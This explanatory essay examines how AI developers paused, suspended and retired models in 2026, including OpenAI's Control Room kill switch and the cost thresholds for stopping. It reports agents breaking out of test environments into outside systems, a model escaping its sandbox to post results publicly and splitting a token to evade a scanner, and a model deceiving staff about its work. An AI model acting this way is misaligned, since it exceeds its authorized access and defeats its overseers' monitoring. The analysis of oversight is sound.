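An alert protects people only if the flagged activity stops in time. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. Two weeks later, agents in the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. If staff had suspended the tests in June, OpenAI would have lost some research time but could have resumed them whenever it was ready.

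### The six parts of an automatic suspension

An automatic suspension begins when a measurement crosses a limit set in advance, without anyone having to decide again. Its designers have to make six choices.

| Part | What the designers settle | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the system measures | Connections from a training job to the outside internet |
| Limit | The value that starts the suspension | One connection |
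| Authority | Who approves the rule, and who may override it | The head of security approves it, and the research team may not override it |
| Action | What stops | The model produces no more output |
| Scope | Which jobs, users or models the action covers | The job itself and every job on the same network |
| Restart condition | What must be true before work resumes | An engineer from another team has closed the route, and a repeat of the run can't get out |

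Staff must improvise whatever the designers of a suspension procedure leave out. If the procedure doesn't state the scope, they may stop one job while others keep using the same security gap in the network. Without a restart condition, the suspension is likely to end because of repeated complaints from people who want the work to resume.

In a discretionary pause, a person weighs the evidence and decides to stop. Developers need this option because nobody can write a limit for every danger, and some evidence, such as an expert's doubts about a safeguard, isn't numerical. But it depends on someone who is awake, knows they are allowed to stop the work and is willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes falls between a discretionary pause and an automatic one, because stopping is the default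 but a person still has to do it.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a mechanism for terminating research jobs that use its models. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains how it works. Each research job gets an identifier and sends it with every request for model output. The server running the model checks with Control Room before it answers. Once Control Room has recorded a job as terminated, every server refuses the job's requests, whichever model they are for. OpenAI put the check in the servers because researchers constantly change the code of their experiments, whereas all model output for research passes through a few shared paths.

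The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent approvals to cope with the number of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the servers reject all requests if Control Room itself fails. A monitor, which is another AI model, can send the stop order, so OpenAI can now suspend a single research job without waiting for a person.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other processes may keep running after the job loses access to the model. A program an agent has already started might therefore keep copying files, so staff may also need to cut the job's network connection. OpenAI has not published any independent tests of Control Room, the number of jobs the system has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

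### What to stop first

A developer's possible responses range from removing one tool to halting all its training. The table lists them from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | What continues | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | The model's other work | OpenAI barred live internet access during frontier training |
| Pause one session or account | Everyone else's use | An OpenAI monitor pauses a long-running agent until its user has reviewed what it did |
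| Stop one job | Other jobs with the same model | OpenAI ended a training run in September after its agent reached an outside chatbot |
| Withdraw a model from a group of users | Testing, and use by other groups | OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from its own staff |
| Stop most work on one model | Work on other models | OpenAI restricted Astra in August |
| Stop training and testing of the most capable models | Older models and customers' products | OpenAI did this for 11 days from 20 September |
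| Halt all training | Existing products | None of the pauses described below went this far |

The withdrawal of the long-running model is a good example of a limited suspension followed by a restart based on evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what prompted it. Staff had told the model to post some results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted them publicly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for it. On another task, when a scanner blocked a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

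OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity, so it restored limited access. The replays covered only a small set of cases, and a model may not misbehave the same way twice. Under the new monitor, the user also decides whether to resume a paused session, and presumably wants the task finished.

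### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving a model running during a real emergency risks $100 million of damage a day, and that stopping it costs $2 million a day. The expected daily cost of waiting is $100 million multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, so stopping is cheaper once that chance exceeds 2%. Staff who follow this rule will usually find afterwards that the alarm was false, but stopping will still have been the right decision.

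Milder responses need less evidence. In the earlier example of a detector searching a million sessions, only about 0.9% of alerts were correct, too few to justify shutting down the whole model at the costs assumed here. But if pausing one session costs $50 and a real attack in that session risks $100,000, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.05%. The same alert therefore justifies pausing the session while someone reviews it.

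It is usually better to stop the model before checking an alarm. With the same figures, letting the model run during a half-hour check risks about $2.1 million if the alarm is real, whereas stopping it for that half hour costs about $42,000 if the alarm is false. However, if restarting a large training run takes $1 million of engineering work, stopping first is worthwhile only when there is at least a one-in-three chance that the alarm is real. Saving the run's state often makes a restart cheaper, so staff can stop for alarms that are less likely to be real.

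Companies seldom publish the figures needed for a real calculation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the July attack. The estimate excludes the delay to research and the damage to others.

### A hospital under attack

A developer might suspend the model because of a problem elsewhere while a hospital administrator is using it to work out which machines on the hospital's network criminals control. If 30 hospitals and other essential services are in this position, and each loses $1 million a day without the model, suspension costs $32 million a day instead of $2 million. To justify suspension, the alarm would have to be more than 32% likely to be real. The developer would then ignore alarms it ought to act on, but if it left these losses out of the calculation,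 it would abandon hospitals during attacks.

The developer can avoid this choice by keeping the 30 connected while it suspends everyone else, which brings the threshold for the other users back to 2%. How much access the hospital should keep depends on what caused the alarm. If strangers have found a jailbreak, a hospital the developer has already vetted can reasonably keep most of its access. Commerce applied similar reasoning in June when it let listed partners regain access to Mythos 5 first.

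If the model has been attacking systems outside its authorized scope, a trustworthy user is little protection. The hospital could then use an older model, or a tool-free version that reads logs and suspicious files and suggests steps for a person to carry out. Exploit-building can be disabled in every case, since the administrator's first job is to get the intruders out.

The hospital's own account may also have set off the alarm, perhaps because the criminals are using it. If suspension is automatic, the criminals can cut off the hospital's access by sending forbidden requests from its account. The automatic response for such a customer should therefore be mild, such as blocking the individual requests, until someone has phoned a contact the hospital named in advance.

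Emergency access should last for a fixed period, say 72 hours, and one of the developer's staff should monitor it. A hospital has to arrange this access in advance, because nobody can pass an identity check quickly while their email is down. It would also be sensible to keep an open-weight model on a separate machine, like the one Hugging Face's staff used in July.

### Five pauses compared

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work more than once in 2026. The table compares their main pauses by the six parts, combining action and scope.

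| Pause | Signal | Limit | Authority | Action and scope | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, two weeks in summer | The Hugging Face incident | No number published | The company | Stopped this training for its latest models intended for release | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Internal tests and expert assessments | The Critical threshold, which OpenAI could not rule out | The company, under its Preparedness Framework | Stopped Astra work that lacked stricter security | Each job meets the new security requirements |
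| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent's unauthorized internet access | No number published for the wider halt | The company | Stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | Apparently, a review that found intrusions during tests | Unclear | The company | Stopped external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Unclear |
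| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | None | The company | Delayed the next model's first main stage of training | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

People made the decision in at least four of the five cases, and the evidence suggests they also made it in the remaining one, Anthropic's summer halt. The higher-risk training stopped for several weeks, and Anthropic described the halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had found the intrusions by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Such a review can lead people to stop new tests, but it is not a live trigger.

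The Astra pause came closest to following a rule set in advance, because OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI's leaders still had to judge the evidence, and they acted before they were sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

#### Where the computing power went

On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The pause had probably taken place earlier, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* puts it before the Astra restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI also said in the announcement that, immediately after the July incident, it had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, and had then approved these jobs one at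 a time.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI wanted to learn from smaller runs first. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it started the large run on 28 August.

In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web. The allocation to OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. If the danger lay in Astra's abilities, moving the work to weaker models was a sensible response. It also made the pause less disruptive, and so easier to repeat, but it did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole.

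#### The automatic stop that failed

The September incident began when an agent in training tried to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the agent reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later.

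Diario TI reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff were confused about whether they should stop it, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. With the invented figures above, waiting that long would risk about $10 million in a real emergency, while an unnecessary stop of the same length would cost about $200,000. Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, so Control Room would not have helped while people were deciding.

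OpenAI also found that it had misread some alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI had sometimes concluded that the agent had not got out, even though the agent had sent requests to outside services. With a limit of one outside connection, OpenAI would have counted these cases correctly.

Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* dates the decision to halt training more widely to 25 September, shortly after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents. But OpenAI wrote on 18 November that the DNS incident happened on 20 September and that the halt lasted 11 days. This fits Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which reports that work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had therefore probably stopped work about five days before it told the public. Singh dates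 the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day halt and looks like an error.

Before restarting training, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition makes clear that OpenAI decides, but outsiders can't check how confident it is. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Testers nearly always find something, and OpenAI has several layers of protection so that a single vulnerability isn't enough to defeat them. Still, training would probably have stayed paused for longer if OpenAI had required a clean report from outside testers before restarting.

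OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September, recommend a system that alerts on-call staff and automatically pauses the affected training run before it causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would make future pauses less dependent on a person. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

#### What Anthropic delayed

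Reports of Anthropic's 30 November announcement differ on what the company postponed. Johnson writes that the six-week delay applies to the latest model's public release. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, writes that it applies to pre-training, the first main stage of training, which moved from November to January. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also apply the delay to pre-training.

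The second version is almost certainly right. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei does not say how long the pause in releases will be, but says it will last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* lists three separate measures: the training delay, the postponed release of some advanced models, and limits on staff use of one model while testing continued. Smaller research projects continued.

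The pause in releases has the clearest restart condition of the three, because Anthropic can measure how well a classifier works. The training delay ends only when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Mathur says Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

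### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic promised more than this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It committed to hold back a model that was too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, and to define thresholds and warning-sign tests for the next level of risk before training models at the level below. By May 2025 it had dropped the commitment to define warning-sign tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published the changes.

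In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause alone whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic again argued that a developer who pauses alone lets careless rivals set the pace of development.

The size of the lead matters because a company that is three months ahead can pause for two and still be first. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and learns that its next model would be dangerous. Under the post's interpretation, the revised policy would still require a delay. Without a lead, the commitment no longer applies, so it is weakest when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for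 itself how far ahead it is.

The competitive argument against pausing has force when a company is deciding whether to develop a capability that a rival will soon have. It has very little when the company's own agents are breaking into other people's computers, because a rival's progress does not make those agents safer. Most of the summer's pauses were of the second kind. A promise to stop a test immediately if its agents reached outside systems, whatever competitors did, would have put little burden on Anthropic, and the argument it gave for dropping its broader pledge would not have justified dropping this one.

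Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it will sometimes pause without being obliged to. Mathur reports that Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were two months, the delay would use up about two thirds of it. But the company can end a voluntary delay at any time, and its shareholders may come to want it to. Amodei described a general stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely.

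### Could developers pause together?

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way around the competitive problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the capability, take precautions and resume only when they met safety thresholds. The scheme could depend on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a common auditor that would require all of them to pause if one model failed, or a law.

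If the scheme had been in force on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, Anthropic and Google would also have paused related work, so OpenAI would have lost no ground to them. But Anthropic already had Mythos 5 by then. Its Mythos Preview would presumably have triggered a pause in April, and OpenAI would have had to stop work towards a capability it did not yet have. Defenders would also have lost time, unless the pause exempted vetted access.

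Coordination also gives some developers a reason to cheat. A developer close to a release may test less thoroughly to avoid finding a problem, while one that has fallen behind gains from a general pause and may be quick to report a failure. A shared auditor would help with both, but it would need detailed access. Outsiders who saw only OpenAI's total computing use in August would have noticed a fall of about 2% and might have concluded that OpenAI had paused nothing.

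An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a serious obstacle. A legal duty to pause would avoid this problem and bind companies that prefer not to join. Amodei favours legally required training pauses over limits on computing power, because a pause that ends once the safeguards are good enough gives a company a reason to improve them. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. It could write the common tests that coordinated pausing needs, but it could not require companies outside it to pause.

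Companies can also coordinate more loosely, with one matching another's restraint. When OpenAI shelved a model in September, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up or OpenAI released an upgrade. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company had promised to wait, and restraint by one evidently didn't lead the other to hold back for long.

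Even a national law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. Such an agreement would address the competitive problem more completely than a pact among American companies, if both governments wanted it. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but he said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

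### What a retired model leaves behind

Retirement is the lasting withdrawal of a model or capability from use. A developer can do this in several steps, and what remains possible differs after each one.

| Step | What it ends | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking authorization | Permission to use the model for a stated purpose | Someone uses it anyway, because it still works |
| Ending access | Requests from customers, staff or both | The developer switches it on again |
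| Storing the weights | Nothing by itself | Research, a restart or a theft |
| Deleting the weights | The developer's ability to run the model | Use of other copies, or of models trained from it |

Revoking authorization and ending access are separate steps, and a company can easily do one without the other. It may withdraw permission for a model while a forgotten program goes on calling it, or close the public service while an old approval lets an employee switch it back on. Saparning's certificates would help with the first problem because the revocation would appear in their public log. Expiry dates on approvals help with the second. The developer also needs to find the copies held by cloud companies and contractors, and the versions customers have fine-tuned.

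In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the DNS incident.

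OpenAI hopes to retrain the same base model, the version before reinforcement learning, and build later GPT-6 models from it. So it has at most retired a product, while keeping most of the capability. This is reasonable if the faults came from the last round of training, since a new round may avoid them. If they began in the base model, its successors could inherit them, so OpenAI should test each successor for both faults. With GPT-6.2 Astra's release by late November, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed an upgrade by at most two months.

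The model from the DNS incident has come closer to retirement. Mediafax reports that OpenAI will not return it to training and plans a new run with additional alignment measures. This decision doesn't require OpenAI to delete the weights, and deleting them quickly would be unwise because investigators may want to reproduce what the model did.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, that models in tests had misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and that models may have interests of their own.

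A retired model that can build exploits is as useful to a thief as it was when it was running, and a company may be tempted to spend less on guarding it once it stops earning money. The danger is greatest soon after retirement. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a thief who steals a two-year-old model gains little that is not already freely available. A developer could therefore delete spare copies from test machines and contractors' servers at once, keep one encrypted copy offline, and require two people from different teams to unlock it.

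Deleting a model's weights would give outsiders less assurance than it seems to, because nobody can prove that no copy remains, and a successor trained on the old model's answers may have many of the same skills. Deletion makes most sense when a developer can't protect the weights properly and no investigation needs them.

None of this works for an open-weight model after release, because taking down the official copy leaves every downloaded copy in use. If the model does $100 million of damage a day, as in the earlier example, and removing the official copy prevents 1% of it, removal saves at most $1 million a day, even if the developer is certain about the danger. Refusing to publish the weights would have prevented all the damage that depended on the model, so the stopping rule is worth applying before publication. After publication, the developer can warn likely victims and use the model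 to help software maintainers find and fix the flaws that attackers will use it to find.
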